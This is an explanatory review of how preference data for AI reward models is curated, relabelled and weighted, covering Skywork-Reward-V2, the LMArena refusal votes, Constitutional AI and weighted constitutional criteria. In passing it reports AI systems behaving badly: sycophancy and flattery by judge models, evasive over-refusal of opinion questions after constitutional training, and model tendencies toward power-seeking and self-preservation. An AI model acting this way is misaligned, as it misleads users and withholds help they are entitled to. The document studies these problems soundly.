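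Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate the attentiveness of each user instead. They have in mind chatbots that occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, a setting where many people click carelessly. Their idea is to generate the two answers with models of different strength and see how often each user picks the stronger one. If careful users pick it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

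½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5, and one who picks it half the time has an estimate of zero. Developers then discard labels from users whose estimate is below a threshold.

The weak point is the assumption, in Cai and Li's main analysis, that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter or blunter answers would also pick each model about half the time, and the filter would classify that user as careless. Cai and Li show that the two cases cannot be distinguished from votes alone, because a fully attentive user with a μ of 0.6 produces the same pattern as a mostly inattentive one with a μ of 1. They suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account, which would help if people with unusual tastes also ask about different things.

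### The two stages of Skywork-Reward-V2

Luo and colleagues' language-model test and Afzali and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF both used judges from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models whose training data was itself filtered by models on a large scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models, and over 95% are in English.

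The first stage ran for eight rounds and combined human and machine labels on fewer than a million pairs. Language models first described each pair, including how controversial it was and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then labelled some of the pairs, using search engines and AI tools but making the final decision themselves. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model, found the human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar unlabelled pairs. A group of language models labelled these after seeing up to eight similar human-labelled examples.

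This stage produced two reward models. The researchers trained the "gold" model only on labels that people had verified. They trained the "best" model on the language models' labels and chose the version that most accurately predicted the human labels.

The second stage applied these models to the remaining tens of millions of pairs, with no further human labelling. The language models judged a pair again only if the best model disagreed with its original label. A consistency filter then kept a pair only if its original label matched the gold model and also matched either the best model or the language models' judgment.

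That left about 14 million discarded pairs, which the standard Skywork models do not use. For one experimental model, the researchers reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them to the training data.

Curation made a large difference. The standard 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven tests of reward models, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. The experimental model reached 88.6. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced almost no improvement.

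Human labels were essential to this result. Models were useful for extending human judgments to a large dataset, but much less useful as a replacement for them. After eight rounds of the first stage, data filtered by both people and models gave a score of 79.0, and adding reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. Filtering with the best reward model and language models but no human examples gave only 74.2, and adding reversed pairs made almost no difference.

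### Do people agree with the filter?

To check the second stage, Liu and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of kept and reversed pairs. The table shows how often people agreed with the label after filtering, and includes results for two older Skywork reward models.

| Reward models used as the filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, Llama 8B | 69% | 57% |
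| Older model, Gemma 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

The last row is good evidence that people would agree with most of the reversals. If the 8% disagreement rate held for all 14 million discarded pairs, people would still disagree with about 1.1 million of the reversed labels.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter reduces systematic bias. The third row is a reason for caution, because requiring two older models to agree did no better than using the Gemma model alone. Agreement between models is informative only if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar data often make the same ones. The best and gold models aren't independent either, since the best model's labels came from language models that had been given the gold model's training examples. Adding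 the best model to the gold one raised agreement by only two points on kept pairs and four on reversed ones.

A human check can reveal a bias that the models share with each other, but not one they share with the people checking. Liu and colleagues do not say how many pairs people judged in this test, or whether the same people had labeled the gold model's training data. If they had, high agreement would partly show that the gold model had learned their standards.

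The small number of annotators makes this more important. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 judgments, one for every 400 pairs in the pool. They prioritized objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs they could not decide on. The gold model was therefore trained on relatively few contested questions, but the second stage used its output on those questions too.

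The overall agreement rate could hide poor results on such questions. About three quarters of the pairs concern objective matters. If people agreed with the filter on 93% of those and on only 65% of the subjective ones, the overall rate would still be 86%. Breaking the rate down by how controversial the pairs are would show whether this happened, and the researchers already had the labels to do it.

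A separate comparison did distinguish objective from subjective pairs. On subjective pairs, language models given human examples reproduced 84% of the verified labels, while people working without AI tools reproduced 76%. The models followed the annotators' standards more closely than other people did. This helps consistency, but people who disagreed with the labels on subjective questions were not necessarily wrong.

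Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, also suggest that the filter captured more than one team's preferences. On a benchmark of 16,000 of these votes, the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, while the best earlier open reward models scored 64.2. But a model can do well on such votes just by predicting the majority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences and that not every discarded pair is wrong. They also had a practical reason to avoid conflicting labels, because in early experiments reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

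### How selection by a model can narrow the data

Selecting examples by a model's scores can also make a dataset too uniform. The clearest measurement comes from supervised fine-tuning on images and text, not from preference pairs. In *Data-DPO*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose a small set of examples suited to a particular model. They trained the model for one step on a batch of examples, measured how much its error on each example fell, and discarded the update. They ranked the examples by this drop, largest first, then trained a small reward model on the rankings and used it to score the whole dataset.

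They used the scores to select 10% of Vision-Flan, a collection of about 186,000 examples covering 187 visual tasks, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the selection. They also tested a quality score from another model and a diversity term, which favours examples unlike those already selected. In the table, 100 is the performance of a model trained on the full dataset.

| How the 10% was selected | Performance |
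|---|---|
| Model preference | 92.33 |
| Model preference and quality | 93.25 |
| At random | 95.30 |
| Model preference and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| All three | 102.63 |

Selection by model preference alone did worse than random choice. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the method picking a narrow range of easy examples that the model learns quickly. Adding the quality score barely helped, because many good examples can still resemble one another. Adding the diversity term raised the score by almost seven points. The three-point gap between model preference and random choice is less certain. A random 15% of the data scored 93.82, lower than the random 10%, so chance can shift these results by a point or two.

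The risk probably carries over to preference data, since any score that consistently favours one kind of example will fill a small selection with it. But this diversity term would not preserve a variety of values, because it compares only the inputs (the image and the question) and ignores the answers. If two examples had the same inputs and opposite answers, selecting one would reduce the other's diversity score to zero. To keep both opinions, a developer would also have to measure how much the answers differ.

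## Relabelling votes against refusals: the LMArena data

Movva and colleagues analyzed preference data from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and found that voters strongly disliked refusals, even of harmful requests. They then reversed up to 1,000 votes and trained a reward model on the altered data, which made the model much better at recognizing safe answers. Reversing votes in this way replaces the raters' judgment with the developers' own, and the experiment's success doesn't settle whether developers should do that.

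### How the method finds and names differences

An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's captures how the two answers differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

A sparse autoencoder makes this record readable by re-expressing each list using a limited set of features. It is a small neural network trained to rebuild the original list from those features. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to represent one recurring difference, such as only one answer using bullet points. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. The network isn't given the votes, so at this stage it finds only the dataset's measurable preferences.

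GPT-5 then names each feature. It reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and proposes a short description, and it repeats this five times with different pairs. A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and records which answer fits each description better. The researchers keep the description that best tracks the feature and discard features that no description tracks reliably. On average, about 20 of the 32 features were kept. The average correlation between features and their descriptions was only 0.33, so a name is a rough guide to what the feature responds to.

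Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to the votes:

P(A wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression fits a, b and c. Including length helps avoid mistaking a preference for longer answers for a preference for the feature. The researchers convert b into the difference in win rate between answers that show the feature more than their rival and answers that show it less.

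Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, so the features could be checked against what they wrote. A judge model matched 60.4% of the explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The features therefore capture some of the reasons people give, although the method did not use the explanations.

### What LMArena's voters disliked

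The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. On the remaining prompts, refusing the request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. This means a refusal wins roughly 35% of the time against an answer that is otherwise similar. Cautious, noncommittal wording lowered the win rate by 21 points and avoiding sexual descriptions lowered it by 14, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19.

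The refusal feature covers more than explicit refusals. It was active in 16% of pairs, but a judge model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. Another feature, which GPT-5 described as producing explicit content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by just one point.

Still, there is good evidence from elsewhere that users dislike refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how users reacted when a model refused a request and when the same model answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a study by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which refusals on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36% to 8%.

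### Mixing datasets that disagree

Other datasets contain the opposite preference. The table shows features about refusing or fulfilling harmful requests in four of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and the Tülu 3 mixture is a training set for an open model.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
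| Tülu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that break content rules instead of refusing | +10 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |

Refusing loses votes in the first two datasets and wins them in the last two. The effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, because each dataset has its own autoencoder with different features.

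Developers often combine such datasets, and the proportions can decide which preference wins. Suppose compliance beats refusal 65 to 35 in one dataset and loses 33 to 67 in another, with similar prompts in both. An equal mixture gives almost a tie. With twice as much of the first dataset as the second, the ideal model at β = 0.1 favours compliance by about 6 to 1 (assuming a neutral reference model), and with the proportions reversed, it favours refusal by about 13 to 1. A developer might choose these proportions only because one dataset was larger or easier to get.

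The datasets may conflict less than they seem to if their prompts differ. For example, if one contains mostly requests for risqué stories and the other mostly requests for help with crimes, a reward model could learn to reward writing the stories and refusing to help with the crimes. Movva and colleagues say only that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways.

### Flipping 1,000 labels

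Movva and colleagues trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of several answers. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, so far below the 25% expected from guessing that it must have learned to favour unsafe answers.

The researchers then picked the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Voters had nearly always chosen the answer that complied, so the swap mostly turned votes against refusing into votes for it. With 1,000 labels flipped, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Scores on other skills, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The two LMArena releases they used contain about 240,000 votes before filtering, so the flipped labels were probably a few percent of the training data at most.

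The effect is so large partly because flipping votes shifts the margin twice as far as dropping them. Suppose refusals lose 65 to 35 across 100 similar pairs. Dropping 20 of the votes against refusing leaves 45 to 35, still a majority against. Flipping the same 20 gives 55 to 45 in favour of refusing. At β = 0.1, an ideal model would comply by about 12 to 1 after dropping, but refuse by about 7 to 1 after flipping. Movva and colleagues compared the flipped data only with the original data, so their results don't show whether dropping the pairs would have been enough.

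The researchers tested the reward model but did not use it to train a language model, so they have no evidence of how such a model would answer, or whether it would start refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The reward model's accuracy on the safety questions was 46.2%, so it still got more than half of them wrong.

The same flips also changed LMArena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing even a few votes can change which models rank at the top. But the shifts here are much broader than a swap between closely ranked models, which suggests that attitudes to refusals do influence the rankings.

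### Should the developer overrule the voters?

The main argument for relabelling is that a vote records only whether the person who made the request liked the answer. Someone who gets useful help with a crime may be pleased, but the victim has no vote. User satisfaction can also be a poor guide even when nobody else is affected. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, so training on satisfaction alone would reward a model for making up answers.

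Other developers have reached a similar conclusion. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from users' reactions in real conversations, includes a separate step that validates refusals judged justified on safety grounds.

The objection to relabelling is that it hides what voters actually preferred. The relabelled dataset records that people preferred refusals they had rejected. This would mislead anyone who later used it to learn what users want, unless the developer had kept the original votes. Dropping the pairs would at least avoid recording false votes.

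It is also debatable how many of these refusals were right. Movva and colleagues describe the strongest examples as correct refusals of toxic requests. All four that they published are requests for fiction. One hints at a sexual relationship with an animal, but another asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Novels and films often cover that subject, and many people would see no harm in writing about it. Overruling voters is much easier to justify when an answer would help someone hurt a third party than when the answer is merely distasteful.

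The refusal feature is poor at distinguishing a refusal to help with a crime from a refusal to write a dark story, because the autoencoder processes only the answers, not the prompts, and the two refusals can look almost identical. A developer who wanted to overrule voters only on dangerous requests would have to sort the pairs by how harmful the request is before flipping any labels.

Some voters may also have objected to how the model refused. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding an explanation to occasional refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale. If a voter was reacting to a curt tone, flipping the vote teaches the reward model that the curt refusal was the better answer. Collecting new pairs in which both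 answers decline the harmful part, but one explains why or helps with the rest, would make more sense. People could then vote on how the model refuses, which they can rarely do with LMArena's pairs.

Replacing human voters with a judge model is still a choice about whose values count. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that judge models rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did. There was no such gap for refusals that cited a technical limitation. A developer who switches from human votes to a judge model therefore makes training more favourable to ethical refusals, even without changing any labels.

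### Why raters voted against sustainability

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, about as large an effect as the one for refusals on LMArena. The examples suggest that raters disliked environmental advice they hadn't asked for. One person asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Another wanted help building a website as a beginner, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

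Movva and colleagues conclude that the subject was irrelevant to these prompts. It may have appeared in the answers because the developers had asked a model for four answers with diverse values, and a model can follow that instruction by forcing a value into an unrelated question.

Irrelevance probably isn't the whole explanation, because the effect also varied with raters' politics and country. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each preference varies between individuals, and if that variation follows a bell curve, as their model assumes, about one rater in ten favoured answers that mentioned sustainability. Some votes probably expressed a value, and the average of −34 points combines them with many complaints about relevance.

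A reward model trained on these votes could learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, including answers about how to cut a household's emissions. Adding prompts where sustainability is relevant, and letting people vote on the answers, would be a better remedy than relabelling, which would teach the model to reward irrelevant advice.

### How reward models exaggerate patterns in their data

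Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models respond to incidental patterns like this one. They rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or more full of jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. People and models then chose between the versions. All four reward models in the study had learned from an earlier Skywork dataset.

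On average across the five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models tended to prefer them (+0.36). On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Some of these preferences were only weakly present in the training data. When just one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Even a slight preference like this can produce a strong bias. A reward model that learned it exactly would score jargon 0.18 points higher, so it would always rank the answer with jargon first when two answers were otherwise equal. At β = 0.1, a language model trained on that score would favour jargon by about 6 to 1. The same effect may help explain why the LMArena reward model did so badly on safety, even though refusals had won roughly a third of the votes.

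Reward models did not exaggerate every preference. They favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery no more than people did. Judge models did worse on flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models without changing existing votes. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and added a new pair in which the original chosen answer was still marked as better. This reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left general benchmark scores essentially unchanged. But it overcorrected where there had been little or no excess to remove, raising disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. Like the flipped labels on LMArena, the added pairs reflect the developers'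 view of what counts as a fault, so it is worth checking first that people share that view.

Flipping or removing individual pairs also works only if the problem is concentrated in pairs that a developer can find. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a case where it wasn't. The method it tested compares the difference between a pair's two answers, as represented inside the model, with the change that DPO made to the model's behaviour. In earlier work by Xiao and Aranguri, removing the 30,000 pairs that matched best eliminated 63% of one unwanted behaviour. But removing as many as 60,000 pairs had no effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks, probably because the tendency was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

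### Summarizing votes as written principles

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) proposed a different way to find out what a preference dataset teaches. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce labels, while their method infers principles from existing labels. A language model reads individual pairs and suggests rules that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group and has a model apply each rule to the data. The rules that best predict the votes become the constitution, which a judge model then uses to label pairs that weren't used to create it.

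In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human labels in AlpacaEval, a set of answers to general instructions. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels. With one derived from just 65 pairs, they matched 66%. The principles had therefore captured a pattern in the data that went against GPT-4o's own preferences. The researchers call their constitutions "lossy" and note that different lists of principles can fit the same votes.

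Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten preferences per dataset from each. Of the 50 features from their autoencoder, 43 significantly predicted the votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from the other method. None of the principles captured LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF. When both sets were used together to predict the votes there, eight principles remained significant, compared with four of the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder tends to find specific patterns and the other method broad ones, so a developer might reasonably use both.

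A list of principles also leaves a lot undecided. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), who include two of the people behind the original method, applied the same principles in two ways. They first gave a judge model the whole list, then counted each principle as one vote and followed the majority. The two procedures picked the same answer only 73% of the time. The list doesn't specify which principle should prevail when two conflict, so the judge model has to decide, and it may rely on its own priorities.

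Models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they picked the same answer about 72% of the time, whereas a single model agreed with itself about 81% of the time when asked repeatedly. Clifford and colleagues improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting mediocre ones. This raised the judge model's agreement with the majority count to 78%, but its accuracy in predicting people's votes rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

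These gaps matter for a preference like the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. A constitution might include one principle in favour of fulfilling requests and another against harmful content, without ranking them. A judge model that favours refusals more than the voters did could then side with refusing when the two principles conflict, and a developer couldn't tell this from reading the list of principles.

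## Written principles as judge and filter: from Constitutional AI to weighted criteria

Findeis and colleagues inferred principles from votes people had already cast. Developers more often write the principles first and have a judge model apply them.

Developers can use a written principle to label a pair that nobody has rated, overrule a person's label, or exclude a pair that the principle cannot decide. Labelling is the best documented of these uses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced it at Anthropic, which later trained its Claude models with a published constitution. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, cite later examples from OpenAI, including Rule-Based Rewards, in which a language model grades answers against written rules and fitted weights combine the grades. Their own method excludes any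 pair that its rules cannot decide.

Public examples of a written principle overruling individual human votes are much harder to find. *WildReward*'s check on whether a refusal was justified comes close. Movva and colleagues reversed votes based on a pattern in the data rather than a written rule.

### How Constitutional AI labels a pair

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. In an earlier project, raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial questions.

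The researchers started from a model trained only to be helpful, so it went along with many harmful requests. In the first stage, this model answered provocative prompts, then criticized and rewrote each answer four times, each time following one of 16 principles drawn at random. When a user asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against the hacking. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

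The second stage produced the preference pairs. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model received the prompt, both answers and a single principle, again drawn at random from a list of 16. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the judge's probability for each answer as the label, so a pair could count as 70% for A and 30% for B. They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used that model for reinforcement learning.

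Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison was not quite fair, though, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers but had not told the raters whose labels trained the other model to do so. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions, which the researchers could also have given to human raters in a new round of labelling.

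### How a list of principles becomes a set of weights

Because the judge applies one randomly drawn principle to each comparison, the reward model learns roughly the average of the judge's verdicts under the 16 principles, much as it would learn the average view of 16 raters. A consideration that appears in three principles has three times the influence of one that appears in only one. Bai and colleagues describe many of their rewriting principles as quite similar to one another, and say they chose their principles ad hoc for research.

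Suppose that 12 of the 16 principles lead the judge to give answer A a probability of 80%, and the other four lead it to give B 80%. The average label is then 65% for A, and at β = 0.1, with a neutral reference model, the ideal trained model favours A by about 490 to 1. Adding four principles that only reword the ones favouring B lowers the average to 56% and the odds to about 11 to 1.

The judge's confidence also affects the trained model. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the same assumptions, a label of 60% leads to odds of 58 to 1, while a label of 99% leads to odds of about 10²⁰ to 1.

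Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles in the rewriting stage and found no significant effect on how harmless the answers were. But they measured harmlessness as a single score, so they could not tell whether a different list shifted emphasis from one kind of harm to another.

### One general principle against specific ones

If it matters so much which principles are on the list, a developer might prefer to write a single broad one. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared the principle "do what's best for humanity" with specific principles that discourage five traits in a model: a stated desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having its own identity.

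In the most controlled comparison, two 175-billion-parameter reward models learned from the same questions and answer pairs, and only the principles used to label the answers differed. The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. It did worst on self-identity, where its reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. With the general principle, smaller models did poorly on most traits, and performance jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters.

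A reward model trained with the general principle on a wider range of questions did better on ordinary harmfulness than one trained on human labels. The test used 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had all agreed, so it leaves out contested cases.

The "single" principle was a set of nine questions, and the judge again received one at random. Four were about which answer is less threatening, risky or harmful, three about whether the AI puts humanity ahead of its own interests, and two about what a person who cares about humanity would prefer. Even a constitution built on one idea therefore gave avoiding danger twice the weight of a benevolent person's preferences.

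This may help explain why the language models trained with these principles became neutral on almost every question of opinion, although nobody had written neutrality into the principles. When asked whether they would say "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", they answered no, and their longer answers explained that an AI system should not express opinions on the subject. A judge looking for the less risky answer could easily favour one that takes no side. The model trained without human helpfulness data also became evasive after about 250 training steps.

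Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that the approach lets the AI decide what is good for humanity. They expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and to come in some complicated way from its pretraining text. A short constitution leaves more of these decisions to the judge model than a long one does.

They also found that the choice of answers still limits what a model can learn from a principle. The best reward models learned from answers written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model rather than a 175-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the smaller model's answers were more varied, which gave the judge more to choose between.

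### From 1,127 public statements to 75 clauses

Anthropic's researchers wrote these principles themselves. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for principles instead. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. This process produced the 75-clause constitution that the sortition researchers later used as a standard of comparison.

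The researchers cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and any they considered irrelevant. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. But the statement also expresses a view about privacy and crime, which a judge model could have used to choose between two answers.

The researchers then sorted the participants into groups according to how they voted, which gave two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement got the score

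score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

and those below 0.723 were left out. A statement with just over 85% agreement in both groups would pass. One with 95% in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would score 0.665 and fail, even though about 86% of all participants agreed with it. No statement could pass with less than 72.3% in either group. Since the score counts only agreement, a "pass" lowers it as much as a "disagree". The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements failed.

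The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. The resulting cut-off of 0.723 has no special justification beyond matching that number. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on law and AI, describes this process as a kind of majority rule. A clause did need a majority's support, but the product rule requires more, because it gives each of the two groups something close to a veto. It doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups. A veto can also only keep clauses out, so when the groups disagree, no clause gets in and the judge model has to settle the question using its own tendencies and whatever other clauses seem relevant.

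Merging similar statements kept popular ideas from gaining weight through repetition. In Anthropic's constitution, by comparison, "harmless" appears six times. But weighting every idea equally is also a choice, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others. They mention sampling principles in proportion to their scores as an alternative.

### What the public constitution changed

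The researchers trained one model with the public constitution and another with Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on knowledge and mathematics tests. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test. Human raters found the Anthropic model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

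The public constitution places more emphasis on objectivity, which seems to explain two differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model declined political survey questions more often, and its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. A constitution written by a representative sample thus produced a model that reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less. Participants may have wanted this, since people can prefer an impartial assistant to one that shares their views.

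Some clauses probably had little chance of working as intended. The researchers trained both models on answers to the same harmful prompts, which they had not adapted to the public's principles. Under one public clause, the judge should choose the answer most accessible to people with disabilities. If the judge draws that clause for two answers about making a weapon, it still has to choose one, and its choice may reflect some other preference. The clause then adds noise or strengthens the judge's existing tendencies.

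### Are the public's opinions firm enough?

Another objection is that people may not hold strong opinions about how a chatbot should behave. Each participant cast dozens of votes on short statements, without seeing examples of how a model would apply them. A vote also records which side someone took but not how much they cared.

The median statement had a gap of 75 percentage points between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of common ground that could "transcend partisan divides". But some of this agreement may not hold when principles conflict. Almost anyone will agree that an AI should be respectful and that it should be honest, yet they may disagree about which matters more when a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. The researchers accept that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it, and they left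 the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Weak opinions can make the list wrong when some statements have softer support than others. If support were equally soft for every statement, the ranking would stay the same, and the researchers would still have chosen the same 95 ideas. But suppose 90% of both groups agree with a statement, giving it a score of 0.81, and 15% of those who agree would pass if they thought about it longer. Agreement would fall to 76.5% in each group and the score to 0.59, well below the cut-off. Another statement with 86% firm support in both groups would keep its score of 0.74.

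Researchers could test for this by asking the same people again a few weeks later, or by reversing the wording of some statements. A more useful test would show people two answers that each satisfy a different clause and ask which they prefer. Ordinary raters also make quick judgments, but they at least see the answers they are choosing between. Until someone runs such tests, the votes are better evidence of what people would accept than of what they would insist on.

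### Turning a constitution into weighted criteria

A constitution gives little guidance on how much each of its principles should count. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried to make those weights explicit. They had Claude Opus 4.7 divide Anthropic's January 2026 constitution into 329 criteria, each with a definition and a scoring scale. About 60% of the criteria concern avoiding harm or being helpful. The researchers scored opposite faults separately, such as overly harsh and overly soft feedback.

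Some criteria, such as sycophancy, require a comparison. The judge model compares the original answer with a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the original differs in substance in the direction the user wanted, it gets a higher sycophancy score.

The experiments used 89 of the criteria. The researchers kept those whose scores, in one or more of their tests, varied at least as much as the scores of a yes-or-no criterion that applies to 10% of answers. They also kept every criterion whose weight they planned to change. This saved a lot of grading, but a rare behaviour could drop out of the reward even if it was serious.

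An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores:

reward = Σ wᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. To set the starting weights, the researchers gave a model the whole constitution and had it rank the candidate answers to each of about 800 prompts. They then calculated the weights that made these rankings most probable, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two answers. They did this separately for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, with each model scoring and ranking the answers used for its own training.

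The starting weights therefore describe how each model applied the constitution, which sometimes differed from what the text says. The constitution opposes sycophancy, but Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, while Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. A developer could see such mismatches in the list of weights, but with an ordinary reward model would have had to discover them through testing.

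### Which weights the researchers changed

Gaebler and colleagues changed a few weights, then fine-tuned the model on the candidate answer with the highest reward for each prompt. This filters out the other candidates, so a new weight affects the training data for a prompt only if it changes which answer ranks first.

Suppose answer A's starting reward is one standard deviation higher than answer B's. A develops the liberal side of an argument two levels more fully than the conservative side, and B does the reverse. At the researchers' setting of 1, each extra level of conservative argument adds half a standard deviation, and each extra level of liberal argument subtracts half. A loses one standard deviation and B gains one, so B now leads by one and enters training. If A had started three standard deviations ahead, it would still lead by one and would enter training instead.

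| Weights changed | Main effect | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative argument up, liberal argument down by the same amount | Answers became more conservative in all three models | Little change in harmfulness |
| Four helpfulness criteria up | Answers became more helpful | Answers to harmful requests became more harmful, and some of the most conservative models became more liberal |
| Penalties for bending towards or away from the user's opinion | Ratings of a text depended less on whether the user liked it | Some dependence remained |

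The effects carried over to material the researchers had left out of training. The political shift also appeared in seven other policy areas, including abortion and guns, and training against sycophancy on poems and mathematical solutions also reduced it on written arguments. The researchers could move Gemma and Qwen at least as far in both political directions as any of the existing models they used for comparison.

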